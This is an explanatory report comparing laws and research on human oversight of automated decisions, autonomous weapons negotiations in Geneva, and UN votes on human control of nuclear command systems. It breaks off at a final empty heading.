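In the United States, private companies' oversight duties come mainly from state law. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make that judgment. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also require businesses to let people either opt out of automated tools in decisions such as lending and hiring, or appeal to a person. The regulations cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human judgment. To claim that a person made the decision, a business must have a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers other information and has authority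 to change the result.

Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had applied. From January 1, 2027, people can ask for "meaningful human review" under the new act if an automated system helped to refuse them a job, a loan, housing or a public benefit, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. Article 22 itself sets no requirements for a reviewer as demanding as these. However, companies must provide the review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

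The Trump administration wants to override such laws, and in its December 2025 order against state AI laws it criticized Colorado's original act by name. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has so far declined to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress new recommendations for a national framework. Federal courts are also reviewing the constitutional limits of state AI laws (PPC Land, 2026). California's and Colorado's oversight duties could therefore disappear before or soon after they take effect.

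| Rule | Who must do what | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Companies and agencies must offer a person when software alone decides | Applies since 2018 | €20 million or 4% of turnover | 5 |
| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers build in oversight; users appoint trained overseers | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 4 |
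| China, privacy law Article 24 | Companies and agencies must explain automated decisions and respect a refusal | Applies since 2021 | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 4 |
| China, recommendation algorithms | Platforms offer an off switch and intervene in what they promote | Applies since 2022 | 100,000 yuan | 4 |
| China, generative AI | Providers train labelers and stop illegal output | Applies since 2023 | Set by other laws | 4 |
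| China, human-like companions | Providers protect users, especially children | Applies since July 2026 | Set by regulators and other laws | 4 |
| China, courts | Judges decide for themselves | Applies since 2022 | Discipline inside the courts | 3 |
| China, AI agents | Developers leave users the final decision | Issued May 2026 | None | 2 |
| South Korea, framework act | Companies have people supervise high-impact AI | Applies since January 2026; fines on hold | 30 million won | 4 |
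| United States, budget-office memorandum | Federal agencies provide oversight and appeals | Applies since April 2025, with a year to comply | Agency must stop using the system | 3 |
| California, health insurance | A qualified professional decides on denials of care | Applies since 2025 | Set by insurance regulators | 4 |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses offer an opt-out or a human appeal | Adopted; applies from January 2027 | About $8,000 per intentional violation | 4 |
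| Colorado, 2026 act | Companies review adverse decisions on request | Adopted; applies from January 2027 | $20,000 per violation | 4 |
| Russia, data law Article 16 | Organizations need consent or a statute, and answer objections | Applies since 2007 | Fines under the data law | 4 |

### One refused claim in Lyon, Denver and Chengdu

Suppose a woman with almost no income applies for basic welfare, and software refuses her claim before any official has looked at it.

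When a woman in Lyon claims France's minimum income, French law lets the agency automate the decision if it tells her so and can explain in detail how the program treated her case. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without an official's control and approval, so a self-updating model could not lawfully refuse her claim on its own. If she appeals to the agency, a person has to decide the appeal, and after that she can go to court. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will also require a trained overseer, but if the agency has already installed its software by then, she may have to wait until August 2030 for that protection.

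In Denver the nearest equivalent is food assistance, a federal program that the state runs. Federal rules require a public employee to decide who is eligible, so software alone should not refuse an applicant. If it does, she has 90 days to ask for a hearing before an official who took no part in the decision. Colorado's new act also covers decisions about public benefits, and may give her a plain account of the software's role and a chance to correct her data. Its test of commercial reasonableness is odd for a welfare office, and she gains less from it than from the older hearing.

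In Chengdu she would apply for the minimum living allowance. The privacy law binds government agencies as well as companies, so she can demand an explanation and refuse a solely automated decision. An agency that ignores her faces no turnover-based fine, but a superior body can order it to correct the mistake and discipline the officials responsible. She can also ask for administrative reconsideration or sue, because China's administrative litigation law specifically covers unpaid living allowances. But the judges depend in many ways on the same local authorities.

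All three women can reach a person, mainly through welfare and administrative law that contains little or nothing about AI. On this point the Chinese text is closer to the European one than one would expect from the state-driven model, because it limits officials as well as companies. The three cases differ most in how independent the reviewer is, and comparing only AI rules would not reveal this.

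### Does a human overseer change the outcome?

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. When the state later rechecked the accusations, about 85 percent of those the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving an employee. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure their effect precisely. They probably helped, but the error rate was still unacceptably high.

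*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, is the best-known critique of oversight rules. Green surveyed 41 policies and compared their expectations with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do both in biased ways. He also argued that having an overseer makes officials more comfortable buying flawed software and gives them someone to blame when it fails.

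Later experiments support only part of this. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people did not follow advice more readily when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. Some participants did follow the algorithm selectively, when its advice matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, but this pattern did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that officials had become careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International (2021) found that the employees who reviewed cases flagged by a risk model in that scandal were not told why the model had flagged them.

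Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters judge job applications with AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found the reverse problem in radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so its help did not improve their diagnoses on average. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mostly in tasks that, like oversight, involve choosing between options.

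A little arithmetic explains how adding a careful person can make decisions worse. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *r* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. She reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

In a hypothetical case, software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5 percent wrong, which is 50 errors. An overseer who corrects 60 percent of the errors fixes 30, but if she also reverses 4 percent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 new errors, and the total rises to 58. If the software gets 20 percent wrong, the same overseer cuts the errors from 200 to 112. Oversight by people of fixed skill therefore helps most with poor systems and can do net harm with good ones. Dell'Acqua's result suggests that people check less carefully as the software improves,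 so their skill is not fixed.

Defenders of oversight can reasonably object that the calculation counts all errors equally. Paying someone a benefit she is not entitled to costs the state a little money, but refusing one she needs may make her lose her home. Laws such as Colorado's, which offer review only to people who have been refused, correct the more serious kind of error.

Defenders of human oversight also have field evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen calls about child abuse see a risk score for each family. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. A later study of the same office by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated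 that the algorithm alone would have selected Black and white children for investigation at rates 20 percentage points apart, and that the workers' decisions reduced this gap to 9 points.

Unlike the officer with four hundred refusals a day, these workers heard the caller, could look up the family's records, and had discretion that their managers expected them to use. The laws that come closest to reproducing those conditions specify a reviewer's evidence and authority, as Colorado's and California's do. A bare right to "human intervention" could just as easily result in a reviewer like the Michigan clerk.

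Green proposed shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them, and the public would have a chance to reject the plan. The laws in force regulate overseers' training and powers much more than their results. Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system "effectively". Its application was delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and those standards could still define "effectively" by how many errors overseers catch in a test.

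## Who supports binding rules on human control of weapons?

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. About 100 countries want binding rules on these weapons, but large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. China supports a ban, but only on weapons that almost no army would want.

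Governments on all sides accept that the existing law of war applies. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. Governments disagree about whether this law is enough when a machine finds the target.

### Control or judgment

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol ten kilometers of road for an hour and attack any armored vehicle it recognizes. Nobody looks at the vehicle before the drone strikes it. Whether a human is still in charge of that attack depends on the standard used for human control.

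Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross want the law to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters want a minimum standard for every army. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For all others, it wanted limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and a person able to step in and switch the weapon off. The commander's drone might meet these requirements if there are no civilians near the road and somebody can call the drone back.

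The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave "meaningful human control" a more exact meaning. On their account, a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and if at least one of those people understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A drone that mistakes a school bus for an armored vehicle fails this test even if someone was watching a screen.

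The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. In a 2018 paper for international talks in Geneva, American officials called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even between different functions of the same weapon. They also distinguished judgment from control of the machine. On this view, a commander who chose the road, the hour and the type of target for a drone strike has exercised judgment, even if the drone can no longer receive an order to turn back.

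There are good arguments for the American standard. A frightened soldier holding a rifle has full control of the weapon and may still shoot the wrong person. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would often fire too late if a sailor had to approve every shot.

The wording matters mainly because it determines who judges whether there was enough human involvement. Other governments can accuse an army of falling below a minimum set by treaty, but if the standard is whatever is "appropriate", the army using the weapon decides, and outsiders have little basis for proving a breach. The two standards would often allow the same attacks, and are most likely to conflict when an army sees a military advantage in going below the minimum, for example when an enemy jams the radio link to its drones.

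### September: three clauses disappear

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. From 2024 an expert group worked on elements of a future "instrument" without having to settle whether it would be binding. The group's mandate expired at the end of 2026.

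The group's last session opened on August 31, 2026. Most countries supported the draft, but American and Russian diplomats proposed late changes and deletions, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The Americans also formally asked at least six other governments for support.

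NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the investigation, on the last day the organizers turned off the cameras, campaigners and other observers left the room, and the diplomats argued over the text for about 15 hours. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The American and Russian governments did not answer the newspaper's questions.

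According to these sources, the two delegations had the following requirements removed:

- Weapons must function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.
- Users must take ethical considerations into account.
- People must check military targets that AI has identified before an attack.

Human Rights Watch says the draft's scope also narrowed from international law as a whole to the law of war, according to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That would leave out human rights law, which matters when police or border guards use the same weapons.

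The third deletion is the most important for human control. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The protocol does not settle whether they may leave that verification to software. The deleted clause would have ruled this out, at least for targets that AI had found. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the *Post* that the result could be machines making "life-and-death decisions without human control". The draft was not law, so the deletion authorizes nothing, but it removed the clearest statement of a human's role from the text that treaty negotiators were likely to start with.

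All 128 parties accepted what was left of the text on September 5. Tom Berendsen, foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, called it an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties had at least agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

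### November: "negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which could order formal negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty in 2027, after 25 days of negotiation. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

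The conference opened on November 16 with Russia blocking the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In a video message to the delegates, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026.

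By the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one, according to the legal news site Jurist. That would be about three-quarters of the convention's parties if all 98 belong to it. But the count comes from a group that campaigns for the treaty, and it includes states that are only open to one.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days:

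| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets, the drafters' sign for disputed words |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
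| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument |

Løvold reports that most of the concessions came from the pro-treaty majority, which hoped to win the support of the United States and Russia. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. In the adopted version, the expert group works on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties decide only afterward whether it will be binding.

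The word "elaborate" matters here, but it does not by itself rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the Geneva group doesn't know whether it is writing a treaty or advice, and any party can block the binding version at the end.

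The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The description is defensible because the earlier mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

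Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must look outside the Geneva convention, and there are precedents. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within days. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines also came from outside the Geneva convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, though its supporters argue that it made mines harder for even those countries to justify. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared a Russian attack, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason.

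### The reasons each side gives

American officials argue that the law of war already governs every weapon and that people, not machines, have to obey it. They favor something closer to voluntary guidelines, and Le Poidevin found that Russia, India and Turkey do too. In another 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials argued that autonomy can reduce civilian deaths, for example by making weapons more accurate, so a ban meant to protect civilians might lead to more deaths. This is possible, but it depends on how reliable the weapons are, and reliability was one of the requirements removed in September.

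The majority, who support a treaty, argue that the existing law on choosing targets was not written with machines in mind. For example, the rule against excessive civilian harm requires a commander to weigh the expected harm against the expected gain, but a drone may strike 50 minutes after launch, when a bus has stopped beside the armored vehicle it is targeting. Lawyers who think the old rules suffice reply that the commander should not launch the drone if that could easily happen. Treaty supporters want to turn the rule into specific limits on time and place, so that each army does not interpret it for itself.

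Russian diplomats also maintain that existing law is enough. Jurist reports that in November they cited a 2024 paper in which Russia called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defense interests, within the consensus framework. Russian delegates have objected that "meaningful human control" has no legal meaning and politicizes the talks, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. This view of sovereignty is much like the one behind Russia's rules on domestic models. It also suits Russia because the country has a veto in Geneva but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

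China's position sounds the most restrictive. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva endorsed a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. In a paper for the same talks, Chinese officials defined these weapons by five characteristics:

1. The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes in it or controls it during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
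4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

The commander's drone falls outside this definition because it attacks only armored vehicles and someone may be able to recall it. A weapon that kills regardless of target already breaks the law of war, and no sensible general would buy one that could not be stopped. In 2022 Chinese officials called weapons with these features unacceptable and other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control. They can fairly say that a narrow ban is easier to agree on, but this one would restrict China very little, and it does more to protect an army from losing control of its weapon than to protect the person the weapon attacks.

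European governments agree on the principle of human control but not on binding rules. In Geneva the EU has said that humans must decide on the use of lethal force and remain accountable for it, and the European Parliament called for a binding ban in 2018. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a treaty. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short digest of a *Guardian* article, reports that Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound. The digest is weak evidence of their position in November, but it fits their earlier policy. Since 2022 Britain has used the flexible phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and France and Germany have mostly favored banning weapons that operate outside any responsible chain of command while leaving much of the rest to national measures.

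The dignity argument applies more strongly to killing than to loans. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have power over life and death because it cannot grasp what taking a life means. Critics reply that an artillery shell cannot grasp it either. Defenders answer that a person at least decided to fire the shell at that place and time. France and Germany are not leading the campaign beside Austria, which suggests that European governments do not act mainly on this argument. Both countries have large arms industries and armies that expect to fight alongside the Americans, while Austria is neutral.

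### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects recommend action but are not binding, so they belong at step one of the commitment scale. They are still useful because almost every government has to vote on them in public.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
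| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, November 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | Against | For |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | For |

The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons was mild. It stressed the importance of the human role in the use of force and asked the parties in Geneva to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticizes it for not calling for negotiations to start. A vote for the resolution is therefore weak evidence that a government wants a treaty.

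The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the military AI resolution, which covers uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, such as intelligence analysis. The 2025 text set up informal discussions in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Assembly voted on human control of nuclear command the same day.

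Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for the new resolution on autonomous weapons at the committee stage on October 29, 2026. A year earlier, 156 countries voted in favor in committee and 164 in the full Assembly. Support was therefore growing slightly between the American and Russian deletions in September and the defeat in November.

The United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025, with the change of president. Its policy changed less than its vote, because Biden's diplomats would vote for cautious language but also opposed a binding treaty. They preferred a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which the State Department launched in 2023.

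Other votes follow geography. In 2024 the abstainers included six countries on or near Russia's border (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine), according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Of these, only Poland was still abstaining by December 2025. Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start. In 2023 it argued that the first one was meant to undermine the Geneva convention's work, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

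Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, yet it has urged a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, making it the main exception to the idea that military powers resist limits. Its position may still serve its military interests, since India, its richer rival, would probably gain more from an arms race in these weapons. Military interest is less able to explain why Brazil, an arms exporter, and Belgium, a NATO member, support binding rules.

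### Directive 3000.09

The American military has had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, though people often describe it as a ban. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before the military starts to use them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

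The directive stayed in force through the first Trump administration, and Biden's Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 with the same central standard. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help with reviews, and updated the requirements for realistic testing. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The directive is at step three of the commitment scale.

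The US government is rewriting the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the government 90 days to update it, a deadline that fell no later than September 28. By late September the government had published no update to the 2023 version, Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The delay may only mean that officials disagree. In July, Noah Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

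According to Xinhua's summary of the *Post* investigation, several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble clauses that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. If so, the diplomats opposed international rules that American soldiers already had to follow. The two positions are consistent if the aim was to keep the power to change the rules, because a secretary of defense can revise a directive in a few months, while a treaty would bind later secretaries too. The administration made the same demand of Anthropic when it insisted that elected officials, not a supplier, set the limits on military AI.

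### What armies are building and using

On September 30, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Under a November 30 memo, the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027, and Trump is to receive the name of a proposed commander by January 7, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress has to authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

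The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention human judgment. That omission proves little, since mission statements are short and a person can steer an unmanned drone by remote control. The timing is more informative because, if the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, the command will already be operating when the parties in Geneva decide, in 2028 at the earliest, whether their instrument will be binding.

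According to NV, the *Post* reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each target, checking 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. The requirement deleted in September would therefore not have made such a campaign impossible. It would have been a burden mainly if careful checks took hours, or if people had to make them in the seconds before a drone strikes.

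In Ukraine, jamming creates pressure to give drones more autonomy. Pilots on both sides steer most small attack drones by radio, and the enemy tries to jam the signal. One answer is software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last stretch alone. By the usual definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, though the pilot may be unable to call off the attack after losing the signal. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, an increase that gives Ukrainian officers a strong reason to want it.

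In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out small-scale attacks without a human operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets with an onboard computer. The first claim comes from the company selling the drone and the second from Russia's enemy, so neither shows how common such attacks are.

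Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail kilometers of thin optical fiber, which lets the pilot see and steer until impact without a radio link that can be jammed. The spool adds weight and the fiber can snag or break, but choosing between fiber and autonomous software is partly a decision about how much human control to keep.

A treaty requiring human approval of strikes would be hard to enforce, because a drone that waits for approval one day can attack without it the next after a software change. Investigators who find the wreckage usually can't tell whether anybody approved the strike. The Red Cross's proposed limits on targets and places would be easier to check, since investigators can see whether the drone came down on a tank or in a market.

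## Why did no nuclear-armed state vote for human control of nuclear command?

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly called for human control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. Four of them had already promised that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states probably withheld their support mainly because the text went well beyond the launch decision and came from governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons.

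### What nuclear command systems do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people and equipment through which a government watches for an attack, decides how to respond and gets an order to its forces. In the American version, a missile attack would lead to roughly these steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines.
2. Radars track the missiles, and officers judge whether the attack is real.
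3. Commanders brief the president and present options.
4. The president chooses, and officers check that the order is genuine.
5. They send it to crews on land, in submarines and in aircraft, who launch.

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have less than ten minutes to choose.

AI could enter any of these steps while leaving the choice to the president. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF, includes a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that sources from all three countries discuss AI for early warning, advising commanders and finding targets. Russian sources also mention planning retaliation, and some Chinese experts worry about trusting AI too much. The comparison covers what people in these countries write, since governments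 keep secret what they have installed.

Human judgment can matter a great deal before the launch decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted anyone would start a war with so few. He was right, since the satellites had detected reflected sunlight. Petrov had no authority to fire anything, so a rule requiring human control only over launches would not have required a human in his role.

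A calculation with invented numbers shows why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the warning software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over ten million days it would raise about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 9 percent would be real. If better software cut the false alarms tenfold, about half of all alarms would be real.

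This is a good argument for AI in early warning, but even the better system would be wrong half the time, and officers who had seen it perform well in exercises might stop doubting it. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that there is little data to train or test such systems, and that an enemy could corrupt the data so that the software ignores certain threats.

### What the Assembly demanded

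The vote was on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked governments to put the principle into practice and voluntarily tell other countries how they are doing so, "without prejudice to national security".

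Even this "demand" is at step one of the commitment scale, like the Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons. The Assembly did not define control or oversight either, so a general could argue that software that sorts radar signals already meets the demand if an officer supervises it.

Mexico proposed the text with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The United Nations library's record, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten more sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. All six main sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from having the weapons. The Soviet Union exploded hundreds of nuclear devices in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested theirs on an island that is now part of Kiribati.

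Some supporters worried that asking for human control of nuclear weapons might imply that humans may use them. Explaining its vote, Zimbabwe (2025) insisted that its support was not "a license for any use or threat of use". The Assembly partly addressed this concern by limiting its demand to the period before the weapons are eliminated.

### None of nine

The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

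| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states (9) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0% |
| All other states voting (162) | 118 | 3 | 41 | 73% |

If the 171 votes had been distributed at random, the chance that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor would have been about 1 in 60,000. Governments do not vote at random, and three of the nine coordinated their position, so this figure rules out only coincidence. The nine do not all oppose every UN text on military AI. Britain, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed nor abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution that day.

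None of the 32 countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection voted against the AI resolution. They are NATO's 29 members without nuclear weapons of their own, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Most of them probably abstained, judging by a resolution the Assembly adopted the same day on the nuclear ban treaty, which NATO governments have long opposed. That resolution passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution received almost the same number of votes in favor, and most of the countries that opposed the treaty resolution seem to have abstained on AI. The 32 countries would also fit among the 41 states without nuclear weapons that abstained.

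If so, the allies would neither reject a principle they share nor press their protectors on it. Russia had a similar problem with Kazakhstan, which belongs to the military alliance Russia leads but was one of the main sponsors of a text Russia opposed.

### What several of them had already promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper on responsible practice to the review conference of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia, the other two nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, to make a similar commitment.

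China partly committed to human control on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly quoted both promises in the preamble to its resolution and invited other governments to make similar ones.

| Text | What people must control | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
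| Paper of 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | United States, Britain, France | 1 |
| Lima understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China | 1 |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | None | 1 |

Software covered by one text could fall outside another. A program that decides which radar signals an officer sees helps inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the three Western governments promised human control over it. Under the Lima wording, it could run unattended as long as a person made the final choice. The Assembly's demand could even cover software that schedules repairs to a communications satellite. The word "critical" in the Western promise also lets each government judge what is covered, much as "appropriate" does in the American rule on autonomous weapons.

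In a defense act of December 2024, the US Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. But the declaration creates no duty that a court could enforce, so it adds little to the promise of human control.

North Korea has promised something closer to the opposite of human control. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives all decisive powers to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, but also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. That may mean that a machine would launch the missiles, or that officers would follow an order Kim gave in advance, and in either case he might already be dead.

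### Do the explanations hold?

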